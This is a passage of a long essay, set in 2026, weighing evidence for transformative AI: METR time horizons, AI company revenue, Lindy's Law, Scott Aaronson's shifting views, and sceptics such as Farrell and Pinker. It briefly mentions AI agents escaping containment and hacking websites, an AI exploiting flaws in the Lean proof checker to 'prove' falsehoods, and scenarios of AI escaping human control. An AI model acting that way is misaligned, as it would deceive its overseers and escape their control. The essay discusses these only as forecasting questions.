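| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11 | March 2030 | April 2033 |

The trend persuades people because even the latest of these dates is less than seven years away. Someone who expects the older, slower pace to continue still has to explain why AI won't be doing a year's work at a time by 2030, or why that wouldn't matter.

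### Is human time the right ruler?

The latest horizons are rough estimates. To place a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and few were left that the best models couldn't do. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, attributes this uncertainty to the shortage of very long tasks and the fact that METR has often guessed how long they take humans. In January METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of those had measured human times. METR (2026) reported soon afterwards that models had nearly saturated even the enlarged set. The human times in the November set are again mostly estimates.

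The growth rate is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), including the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two human testers changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every point on a logarithmic chart shifts by the same distance, and the line keeps its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast pace. The slope would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length, as it would if METR had used stronger testers for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't check that without more of METR's data.

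METR's critics have more basic objections than noise. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into the tasks but reject ranking their difficulty for a machine by how long they take a person. A pocket calculator instantly does a multiplication that would take a person ten minutes, and nobody would give it a ten-minute time horizon. In the later *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar for work that has to be reliable, and that the chart covers only software. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that computers score every task automatically, that no task involves working with anyone else, and that mistakes along the way seldom have consequences. He also thinks METR drew its human testers from a small and biased group. In a later exchange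 he said that readers of the chart should not change their beliefs at all, which means treating it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

Other groups have found similar growth. A comment on Schubert's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum cites studies with different tasks and different human testers that also found the horizon doubling about every four months. Horizons calculated from a separate benchmark, WeirdML, doubled about every five months but were nearly four times as long as METR's. These results answer the complaint about METR's testers fairly well, but they do less to answer Marcus and Davis, because the replications also measure tasks by how long they take humans. At least one replication also gave the AI all the information it needed for each task in its instructions, which rarely happens at work.

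The best evidence on real work comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers give to AI agents. From March to October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these four figures, with each band of tasks placed at its midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon on real work therefore also shows a trend, doubling about every five months, but it is nearly twenty times shorter than METR's figure of a working week.

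The trend holds up much worse at a higher standard of reliability. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long, and Google's on tasks about nine minutes long. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and he finds the gap widening. The rough curves above give similar results, although extending them to 80% goes well beyond the data. They put the horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any progress. On these figures, the agents became much more likely to complete a long task but only slightly better at finishing short ones reliably.

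METR's testers are skilled programmers who may be new to the problem, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster, so some of the gap comes from different ways of counting hours. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, five more doublings would make up for it, which would take a year and a half at the fast pace. If it keeps widening, METR's doubling time is the wrong one to use for real work.

For its update, METR also gave models tasks that can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year ago METR rated every design "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those by Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But a handful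 of ratings like these can't establish a trend, and choosing what to work on is a large part of what a transformative AI would have to do.

### Revenue

Schubert thinks revenue requires the least theory. Customers decide what AI is worth to them and pay for it, so researchers don't have to decide which tasks are hard or realistic. Revenue is also closer to what is being forecast, since spending on AI is part of AI's effect on the world.

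Anthropic's revenue growth is the most striking case. Its annualised revenue (roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve) reached $100 million in 2023. The company had announced $30 billion by spring 2026, and reports in early May put the figure near $45 billion.

Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert on the forum, says that simply extending such a trend line is mysticism, not empiricism. Anthropic's annual revenue grew 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion, or about 6.7-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $9 trillion in three more years and $2.7 quadrillion in six. It would pass the output of the whole world, about $111 trillion a year, during 2030. Bouchard compares this reasoning to noticing that a car is accelerating and concluding that it will eventually exceed the speed of light.

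Schubert doesn't need anything so extreme, because he claims only that plausible extrapolations make AI a large share of the economy within a decade, and a plausible extrapolation can include slowing growth. Another commenter, JoshYou, quotes a rule of thumb from investors' data on fast-growing software companies, whose growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. If Anthropic starts at $30 billion with its record growth rate, and that rate falls by a third at each doubling, its revenue after ten years is about $11 trillion, a tenth of what the world now produces. If the rate falls by half, revenue is about $2 trillion.

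It would be very hard for a single company to take in $11 trillion unless AI had transformed the economy. Revenue of $2 trillion would make AI a bigger business than the internet or smartphones, but perhaps one of the same kind. Both figures follow from the same past revenue and an ordinary rule about slowing down, so a reader can't tell from the revenue record alone which to expect. The record does show that Anthropic's growth had not begun to slow by spring 2026. According to JoshYou, the company tripled its revenue in the first quarter of that year, growing faster than the year before. But a leaked company forecast gave about $150 billion for 2029, a sixtieth of what the trend implies if growth never slows.

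Bouchard also argues that the growth so far fits other explanations, including an investment bubble and narrow AI products that are useful but don't lead to anything more general. Schubert replies that the hype objection is stronger against share prices than against consumption, because people who use AI every day can judge its value well. This seems right for firms that pay for AI out of their profits, but less convincing for start-ups spending their investors' money. Bouchard's point about narrow products has limited force, since a collection of narrow systems could still transform the economy.

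### How long does an unexplained trend last?

Bouchard's objection rests on a general principle from the physicist David Deutsch, who said in a TED talk that theories without explanations hold science back even more than untestable ones. Deutsch said that if someone tells you a trend will continue but gives no good account of its cause, "you're being told a wizard did it". He thinks a good explanation is hard to vary. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, and changing any detail of that explanation makes it predict the wrong seasons, but a myth about a grieving goddess would work equally well with a different goddess. Bouchard's example is the stock market, where nobody can forecast a share price by extending the line from the past three years.

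Scott Alexander answers this sort of objection in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out looking exponential and then flattens, and sceptics often say that all exponentials turn into sigmoids. Alexander agrees that they do eventually. The number of people infected in an epidemic levels off, and the airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h for decades. He objects to assuming that the flattening will start just when somebody makes a forecast. Energy forecasters kept predicting that growth in solar power was about to level off, but the growth continued.

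The best way to predict the end of a trend, he says, is to understand what produces it. For someone who understands nothing about it, he recommends Lindy's Law, on which a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning assumes that you have come across the process at a random point in its life. If it has lasted for a time *a*, it will last for at least a further time *t* only if you arrived within the first a/(a + t) of its whole life. So:

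chance that it lasts at least *t* longer = a / (a + t)

When *t* equals *a*, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. Alexander's example is a geyser with a sign that gives the time of its last eruption. If that was ten minutes ago, the chance of another within the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

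People usually date the present era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The rule gives it a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least seven more. That seven-year figure is the median, the only sensible average here because the mean is infinite under this formula. In the projections above, reaching a working year at the fast pace takes 20 months, and the trend has an 81% chance of lasting that long. But the result depends on the starting date, which the rule doesn't determine. The fast pace goes back only to about 2024, and if it is treated as a separate trend, three years old, its chance of lasting those 20 months is 64%.

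Lindy's Law also fails when people know something about a trend's limits. Anthropic's revenue had grown 300-fold in three years and would have to keep growing at that rate for another 4.3 years to overtake the world economy. The law gives that a 41% chance, which is absurd because customers can't spend more than they have. Alexander recommends the law only for cases of true ignorance, and this isn't one.

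AI capabilities are somewhere in between. Forecasters can partly explain the trend: companies build more data centres, improve their algorithms and let models practise on problems with checkable answers. According to Alexander, those who have studied these inputs think companies can keep scaling up at the present rate for another few years. This partly meets Deutsch's demand, but nobody can explain why adding computing power produces new abilities, or say at what point it might stop doing so.

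Under the same partial account, the trend could also steepen. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports METR's conclusion that in October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), counting only abilities that are easy to measure. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI in research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle how much Anthropic's AI contributed without seeing the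 redacted evidence.

Deutsch's principle applies to the sceptic as well, because "it will level off soon" is also a prediction about a trend and needs a cause. Alexander argues similarly that sceptics should either show their model of AI progress or, if they have none, accept the default. But even the default leaves a 22% chance that the trend fails within two years, which is too large to treat its continuation as settled. Schubert and Alexander show that a low credence in continued progress needs defending, but their arguments still leave plenty of room for doubt.

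### What would count as boiling?

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compares forecasting to watching a pan of water that has warmed from 70°F to 150°F. The water looks no different, but if the temperature keeps rising to 212°F, it will boil. Karnofsky hoped to forecast transformative AI in the same way, from some steadily changing quantity, long before anyone could feel it coming. A few people did this with COVID-19 in January 2020, when they saw a small number of cases growing exponentially and worked out that hospitals would overflow.

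Both forecasts depend on a known threshold. We know at what temperature water boils, and health officials knew roughly how many hospital beds they had. Someone who had a perfect record of the water's temperature but didn't know that water boils would predict only that it would keep getting hotter.

Karnofsky looked for a scale of AI ability with such a point marked on it and concluded that experts would fiercely dispute any scale he chose. AI doesn't pass a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to a doctorate, though he notes how convenient that would be. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no program could reliably tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog. He suggests that AI might instead match the abilities of insects, then mice, then monkeys, in which case it might not do a fourth-grader's work until shortly before it could do a scientist's.

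Time horizons are closer to an agreed scale than anything he had then, but they have no marked boiling point either. The table above gives dates from 2027 to 2033 depending on whether transformation requires AI to handle a month's work, a year's or a career's, and we can't tell which from METR's data. Transformation might also require some ability that the scale leaves out, such as judging which problems are worth solving, in which case AI could pass all three targets without transforming much.

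Cotra's method included a threshold, the computation that went into human intelligence, but it covered a range of seventeen powers of ten. Revenue has the clearest threshold, because AI that earned a large fraction of world output would be transformative almost by definition. But revenue is still far below that level, and the way companies usually grow suggests that its growth will slow before it gets there. So a conservative reader can accept from the trends alone that AI will probably be much more capable in two years. Schubert's stronger conclusion, that AI will before long be a large part of the economy, also needs a theory of where the threshold lies.

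## The view that one should wait for events

A person who follows Schubert and extrapolates a trend still believes in something that has not happened yet. A more cautious person treats transformative AI as speculation until certain events have happened. Aaronson describes changing his own mind in roughly this way. His blog, Shtetl-Optimized, contains nearly two decades of his statements about AI, so readers can compare what he now says he was waiting for with what he wrote at the time.

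### Aaronson's statements from 2008 to 2024

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Aaronson answered the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity by about 2045. Aaronson accepted that the laws of physics allow machines smarter than people, but guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", while allowing for surprises. He gave three reasons for not spending his time on the question. Work on hard problems in computer science had taught him to look for an easier question that somebody would have to answer first. He thought that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong goal. Other smart people were also already thinking about the singularity.

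These are good reasons for working on something else, but they are hardly evidence that AI is far away. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it would take a long time. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Aaronson on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, that he agreed with much of the post but that the aim was to avoid being blindsided. He expected people to be able to run simulated human brains on computers within about half a century, and wanted governments to plan for it.

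Yudkowsky and Aaronson discussed the same question in a recorded conversation in 2009. Aaronson now put superintelligence "a few thousand years" away, but said his uncertainty was "in the exponent", so it might take hundreds of years or tens of thousands. Yudkowsky suggested that Aaronson was converting a feeling of difficulty into years, and Aaronson more or less agreed.

Yudkowsky also objected on mathematical grounds that someone so unsure of the order of magnitude should reason as in Lindy's Law. AI research dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so it was 53 years old in 2009. Lindy's Law then gives a 24% chance of success by 2026 and only a 5% chance that it would take more than a thousand years. Aaronson answered that he hadn't meant to spread his credence evenly over all exponents. But in that case "a few thousand years" expressed a definite belief that AI was extremely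 hard, so he was making a forecast as well as waiting for events. His main evidence was how badly early researchers had underestimated problems such as vision.

By 2022 Aaronson's view had changed considerably. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), he published an exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. Pinker argued that "general intelligence" is a meaningless idea. He defined intelligence as the use of information to reach a goal in some environment, so there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and he expected the future to bring only "better and better gadgets". Aaronson replied that a machine that thought whatever Einstein would have thought, a thousand times faster, would plainly count as superintelligent, and that whether anybody can build one is therefore a question of engineering.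 Pinker answered that scientists who think a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster, because science also needs experiments, which run at the world's own pace.

Aaronson thought one advantage of this being an engineering question was that time would make the answer clearer. He expected people to know vastly more by 2030, for example whether language models could reject absurd premises or produce original mathematical proofs. He also described two ways to react to something new and fast-growing. In "February 2020 mode", serious people see that an extrapolation leads to an absurd conclusion and look for the mistake in it. In "March 2020 mode", they decide that the extrapolation was right and ask why nobody prepared earlier. He granted that the first is often better for outsiders, since many disease outbreaks die out. He placed himself at about 26 February, and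 arranged to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety.

Later in 2022, Aaronson's *Reform AI Alignment* treated it as "already baked in" that such systems would change civilisation at least as much as the internet had. The internet is a lower bar than the industrial revolution, but he had accepted a large part of the forecast years before AI solved any famous problem.

In December 2023, some of Yudkowsky's admirers were mocking Aaronson's 2009 estimate, and in *On being wrong about AI* he looked for his mistake. In partial defense, he wrote that hardly any experts had foreseen what happened and that he still knew of no principle from which he could have predicted it. But he had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, not on those who predicted that things would stay much the same. He concluded that nobody should use ignorance as an excuse for assuming no change.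 In June 2024, he published *Situational Awareness*, a post on a long forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. In the comments, he wrote that it was now up to those who saw no appreciable chance of serious danger soon to make their case.

### The essay of September 2026

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) begins with a view that Aaronson says even his most conservative colleagues would have endorsed twenty years ago. On this view, it was wildly implausible that a superintelligence would burst out of some hacker's basement and take over the world without warning. If anything like that was going to happen, people would see signs first. The time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals, and when AIs solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Problems.

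He wrote this a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and he thinks the signs have appeared. He traces the first of them to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a decade ago, and says they grew stronger with language models and agents up to the summer and autumn of 2026. He therefore calls his position, which he writes out as a scream of about a hundred capital As, "merely the conservative, skeptical position of 2006", brought up to date.

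To show that he isn't exaggerating, Aaronson imagines sending the news of those few weeks to himself twenty years earlier. He thinks his younger self would undoubtedly have agreed that it looked like the beginning of a singularity, and that nobody may take back that judgment now.

This is a good way to catch people who have watched AI improve month by month and forgotten how strange the latest results would once have seemed. But it also leaves the decision to somebody who knew less. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. If they had received news in 1958 of the computer victory of 1997, they might well have wrongly concluded that general machine intelligence had arrived. People in 2006 may have been equally wrong about what else a machine would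 be able to do once it could solve a Millennium Problem.

Aaronson is angriest about what he calls a "shell game". When AI does something dramatic, some people say that of course it can do that, nobody ever denied it, and they will reconsider when it does something further. He points out that they did deny it, and predicts they won't reconsider next time either.

The chess case shows that people are sometimes right to replace one sign of transformative AI with another, because they learned that a machine could win by searching enormous numbers of positions while being able to do almost nothing else. A fair-minded sceptic who drops a sign can explain what people have learned that makes it worthless, and can name the next sign before it happens. Even so, someone who has done this for chess, then Go, then conversation and then theorems has been wrong four times about which achievements matter,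 and there is little reason to trust their fifth choice.

Aaronson's comparison with Jesus comes from his life in Texas. Friends ask how he, a Jew and a sceptical scientist, can get along with evangelical Christians who believe that he must accept Christ when Christ returns or go to hell. He answers that being allowed to wait until *after* the return is a wonderful deal. He admits that warnings of AI doom sound like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky comes across as a messianic prophet. But he says people no longer have to believe in arguments and extrapolations, "only in the front-page news". He compares accepting the coming "machine god" after it has solved Navier–Stokes to accepting Jesus after he has come back on a cloud, and calls this "the epistemic bare minimum".

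The comparison is not exact, though. The return of Christ is the very event that Christians predict, whereas a solved Millennium Problem is at most a sign of the event that Yudkowsky predicts. Someone who believes everything on the front page still has to get from a theorem about fluids to a transformed world, and that step is an argument. (The political scientist Henry Farrell rejects the whole picture of AI as a god in Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*.)

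Aaronson still sees "enormous uncertainty" about what the rest of people's lives will look like, but he has no real doubt that they will mostly revolve around AI and how well people manage to direct it. In November he was a little less certain of this. Within a few days AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled questions about the limits of computation that he had expected to be nearly as hard as the most famous problem in his own field. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that the week was very much how he had always imagined a singularity would start, but he hoped that it would "merely" be a singularity for the part of the world that deals with hard mathematics problems. He must think this possible to hope for it, and if it came true, most people's lives would not revolve around AI.

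### Why a layperson might wait

Most people can't tell a good argument about AI from a clever bad one. Scott Alexander described a similar problem with fringe history in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). Immanuel Velikovsky's rewritten chronology of the ancient world convinced him, then a rebuttal did, and then a reply to the rebuttal. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky and whose theories all contradicted one another.

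Suppose ten books each convince a reader of a different account of the same events. At most one account is right, so at least nine of the books convinced the reader of something false. If false arguments in some field convince a reader as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and the reader should keep their prior. Alexander thinks good doctors behave this way when they ignore an ingenious theory of disease until someone has tested it in a trial.

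Arguments about AI can have the same effect. A reader without training may be persuaded by Chalmers's argument for the growth of machine intelligence and then by Thorstad's against it, and be no better able to choose between them. But Alexander limits his policy to notoriously deceptive subjects about which he knows little, and elsewhere he trusts his own reasoning. Also, not everyone can follow the policy, because somebody has to examine the arguments and notice when one is sound.

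People who predict catastrophe also have a poor record, since civilisation has not yet collapsed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a history of popular predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, finds none before the First World War. In the nineteenth century some intellectuals feared that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end, but the public hardly noticed. After 1918 pundits everywhere began to warn that the next war, fought with better weapons, would destroy civilisation, and statesmen responded with the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships. Later generations feared nuclear war, then pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation and global warming, and many people now fear AI.

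Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened in *n* attempts, and it gives 1/(*n* + 2). With the five earlier fears in that list, the chance that the next one comes true is one in seven. With fifty such predictions, it would be about 2%. Neither figure is small enough to ignore when the outcome is the end of civilisation. The record of past fears is also a biased sample, because only people whose civilisation survived can look back on it. Some of the dangers, such as nuclear war, have not gone away.

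The record is also much weaker evidence about transformation than about destruction. When Benjamin Franklin watched the first hot-air balloons, he correctly predicted that air power would someday transform war, but he wrongly hoped that it would convince rulers of the folly of war. Between the wars, some writers correctly predicted that aircraft would bomb cities indiscriminately, but they greatly overestimated what the bombing would achieve. Aaronson made a similar point in his 2024 comments about H. G. Wells and Szilard, who sounded mad when they speculated about atomic weapons and turned out to be correct. The Palladium essayist accepts that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. A layperson can fairly use the record to lower the prior for extinction by AI, but has much less reason to lower the prior for transformative AI.

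Events also have the advantage of being hard to fake, at least in mathematics. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, bet that it would stand. AI companies had retracted several results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one. He also warned that Lean still has flaws, which a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit to "prove" something false.

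A layperson can't read 17 million lines of code, so someone who waits for events still has to trust other people. But it is much easier to trust several independent groups who report that a program ran without errors than to trust one philosopher's judgement about the next fifty years. Reports that AI agents have escaped from containment, the other sign on Aaronson's list, are harder to assess. A reader needs to know what instructions the agents had and whether somebody set up the escape as a test.

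### Choosing the signs

Waiting for events requires some idea of which events to wait for. In 2009 Aaronson told Yudkowsky that he would expect to see ant-level AI, then frog-level AI, and a series of later stages before any superintelligence. Yudkowsky said that AI was already past the ant and heading for the frog. When Aaronson asked how anyone could judge such things, Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know. People who rely on signs this vague can keep waiting indefinitely.

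The list in Aaronson's 2026 essay is much more precise, but he wrote it after the events. *The Singularity Is Far* has no such list. It mentions famous theorems only to illustrate how little anyone at the foot of a mountain can say about the distance to the top. Aaronson may remember correctly what computer scientists used to say to one another, but people looking back on what they once thought impossible tend to remember best the things that have since happened.

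Other evidence supports him. In 2022 he named original mathematical proofs among the things to watch for by 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's claim that for three decades people had named this result, more than any other, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035, so the reason people chose it was not that it seemed imminent.

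Even a sign fixed in advance can become hard to test. Mark Srednicki, commenting on Aaronson's 2023 post, saw nothing to suggest that even human-level AI was close. His benchmark was an AI that could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem when given only the elementary facts the proof needs. AI has since proved much harder things. But today's models learn from text that very probably includes this proof, so the test is hard to run as he described it, and a stubborn sceptic could accurately say that no AI has passed it. Anyone who names a sign should also say whether a harder achievement would count instead.

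### Did waiting teach anyone anything?

People who accepted the forecast early complain that those who wait for events only reach, years later, the conclusion that careful reasoning would have given them at the start. Aaronson concedes much of this. He writes that, by any fair accounting, Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in our lifetimes, and that he, Aaronson, was wrong.

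But the careful reasoners learned from events too. As Aaronson noted in 2023, Yudkowsky seems to have expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but companies instead made progress mostly by building larger neural networks. An outsider in 2008 also had to decide which careful reasoner to follow. Kurzweil was extending exponential curves, Hanson expected simulated brains, and Yudkowsky expected a self-improving program. All three thought something enormous would probably happen within decades. Their agreement was some evidence for this because they reached it by different routes, but it was weaker evidence than it looked because Hanson and Yudkowsky belonged to the same small circle and wrote for the same blog.

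The complaint is stronger against what people believed while they waited. An outsider who gave the forecast 20% in 2008 and raised that to 80% in 2026 did little wrong. One who gave it 0.1% was relying on an opinion about how hard AI is, just as Yudkowsky was, and had less excuse for not examining that opinion. Under probability theory, anyone who expects to see a convincing sign should also be partly convinced already. So a person can reasonably wait before accepting the forecast, but waiting doesn't justify a credence near zero.

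Waiting for events also depends on an argument that warning signs will come before transformative AI does. Aaronson defended this argument in 2009. He had no reason to think that a superintelligence wouldn't arrive within twenty years if nine people in a basement could produce one. But he presumed that it wouldn't happen that way, because new technology usually comes from a worldwide effort, with rare exceptions such as the Manhattan Project. So far he has been right, since the public saw many weaker systems before any that could solve a Millennium Problem. But someone who waits because they distrust arguments is still relying on this one, and might discover a mistake in it too late to act.

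### Waiting to speak

Someone can change their mind long before telling anyone. Hanson touched on this in his 2008 reply, where he wrote that hardly any good academics studied the future of AI, mainly because most academics thought the subject much too silly, and that Aaronson could do a lot of good by helping to change that. Aaronson wrote in 2023 that anyone who says the conditions for some radical change are in place will meet ridicule as well as disagreement. He had been ridiculed himself by people who told him that GPT-3 was no different from the simple chatbots of the 1960s.

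A professor who announces a revolution that doesn't arrive will be taken less seriously next time, so it makes sense to require more evidence for announcing a forecast than for privately believing it. But a hundred experts who each privately give the forecast a 30% chance and say nothing look the same as a hundred experts who give it 1%. Each may then take the others' silence as a reason to lower their own estimate, much as students in Latané and Darley's experiment took one another's calm to mean that there was no fire.

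Experts could say in advance what would change their minds, without announcing anything as settled. An expert could say, "I think this is 30% likely, and if an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis I'll go up to 70%." If the proof never comes, this does little damage to the expert's reputation. If it does come, nobody has to rely on the expert's memory of what would have counted as evidence.

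## The view that the events of 2026 do not settle it

In August 2026 the mathematician Nestor Guillen drafted an essay asking what it would mean if a language model settled both the Navier–Stokes question and the location of the Riemann zeta function's zeros, and showed it to a few friends. He published it in September, the same week that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, as a guest post on the blog of Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. He left the opening unchanged and added a note about the news.

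Aaronson complains that people invent reasons to be unimpressed after each achievement. That complaint doesn't apply to Guillen, who gave his reasons before the event. He expected the result, thinks it matters, and denies that it means machines are about to replace human mathematics. Others who think the year's events leave the forecast open have different reasons, and some of them are really arguing about extinction.

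### Whose achievement is a proof by AI?

Henry Farrell quotes Guillen in Programmable Mutter. Many of Guillen's colleagues regard such news as a nightmare. He calls that a very valid position, but he thinks mathematicians should take pride in the news together. He starts from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for the limits on how much one person can know and work out. People have always needed to process more information than an individual can, and they have managed by pooling what they know. A model that finds a new mathematical idea has learned from what generations of mathematicians wrote down, so its success is partly theirs.

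Farrell had already made a general version of this argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), written with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two other colleagues. The paper compares such models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. On this account, a language model is a new way of drawing on human knowledge rather than a new kind of mind.

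The Navier–Stokes proof fits this description well, since the agents built on the stacked solutions of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Mathematicians may also have been closer to the Riemann hypothesis than the headlines suggested. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians, who are still working through it, months before Alpöge's announcement. If the draft is correct, a person had already done what the AI did, which makes the result less like the arrival of an alien intelligence.

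By Alpöge's account, though, the Riemann proof started from a determinant in OpenAI's October release, which an AI had written, so part of the shared knowledge it drew on was another machine's recent work. Every human mathematician also learns from predecessors, and the engineers of the industrial revolution changed the world while relying on centuries of metalworking and clockmaking. Guillen gives a good reason not to infer from a theorem that machines no longer need us, but a technology can depend on human knowledge and still be transformative.

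His argument does suggest that progress could slow if people stop publishing the work that models depend on. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's worry that AI is using up the good open problems faster than mathematicians can replace them. Tao adds that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas with one another. A chart of AI's past performance would not show this risk.

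### Farrell's objection to the machine god

Farrell also uses Tao's and Guillen's concerns to make a point about public debate. He argues that anyone who accepts Aaronson's picture of a coming machine god will soon find only one question worth asking: whether the god will be good or evil. His example is a pair of scenarios by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, which agree almost entirely about what AI becomes. In one, AI escapes human control and humanity ends up as pets or extinct, and in the other it serves people who are soon spreading through space. That kind of debate leaves out whether mathematicians will keep sharing their ideas, which matters now and would matter even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

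He then considers the possibility that he is wrong, and lists what would have to be true for the usual worry about superintelligence to be justified:

- Intelligence greater than a human's is possible.
- High intelligence is effectively impossible without strong intentions of its own.
- Current AI designs lead to a superintelligence that can turn its hand to anything.

Farrell thinks it extremely likely that greater intelligence is possible, and the other two claims very unlikely. He gives no figures, but credences of 95%, 10% and 10% would match his words. Multiplied together, they give about 1%.

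The two claims Farrell doubts are stronger than the worry requires. Perhaps intelligence can exist without intentions, but it would be enough for developers to give capable systems goals, and companies are already building agents that pursue goals for days at a time because customers want them. Superintelligence could also come from a different design, if one is found within a few decades. Somebody who gives these weaker claims 80% and 40%, and keeps the 95%, gets about 30%. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show that Farrell's total is low largely because of how he words the claims.

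His calculation is also about losing control of a superintelligence, but AI could transform the economy without being superintelligent or having intentions. Farrell doesn't rest his case on the calculation, because he asks only that debate leave room for several ways of thinking about a technology that nobody predicts well. A reader can agree with him and still think transformative AI 70% likely.

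Much of the autumn's scepticism was also aimed only at predictions of extinction. It followed a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10%. *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls such estimates "prophecies" because they all depend on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but thought anyone attempting it would face severe obstacles.

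Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, goes further in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk. He considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. But he has also suggested that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. Even if Kaplan and Vermeer are right about everything, transformative AI is no less likely than before.

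### Pinker's arguments

Steven Pinker's objections are partly about extinction and partly about AI's abilities. In September Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate on AI risk. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers formal debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", and returned to a case he had first made at length in *Enlightenment Now* (2018).

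On ability, Pinker argues that forecasters treat intelligence as an amount of power. They draw a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and extend it to a superintelligence that knows everything. He objects, much as he did to Aaronson in 2022, that an intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

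He also argues that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In his view, being able to work out how to reach a goal is different from having any particular goal, and humans want power because of how they evolved. He mocks the imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns human bodies into raw material, because it would have to be brilliant enough to conquer the world but too stupid to understand what its owners meant. He wrote in 2018 that its builders would have to be clever enough to create it and foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it.

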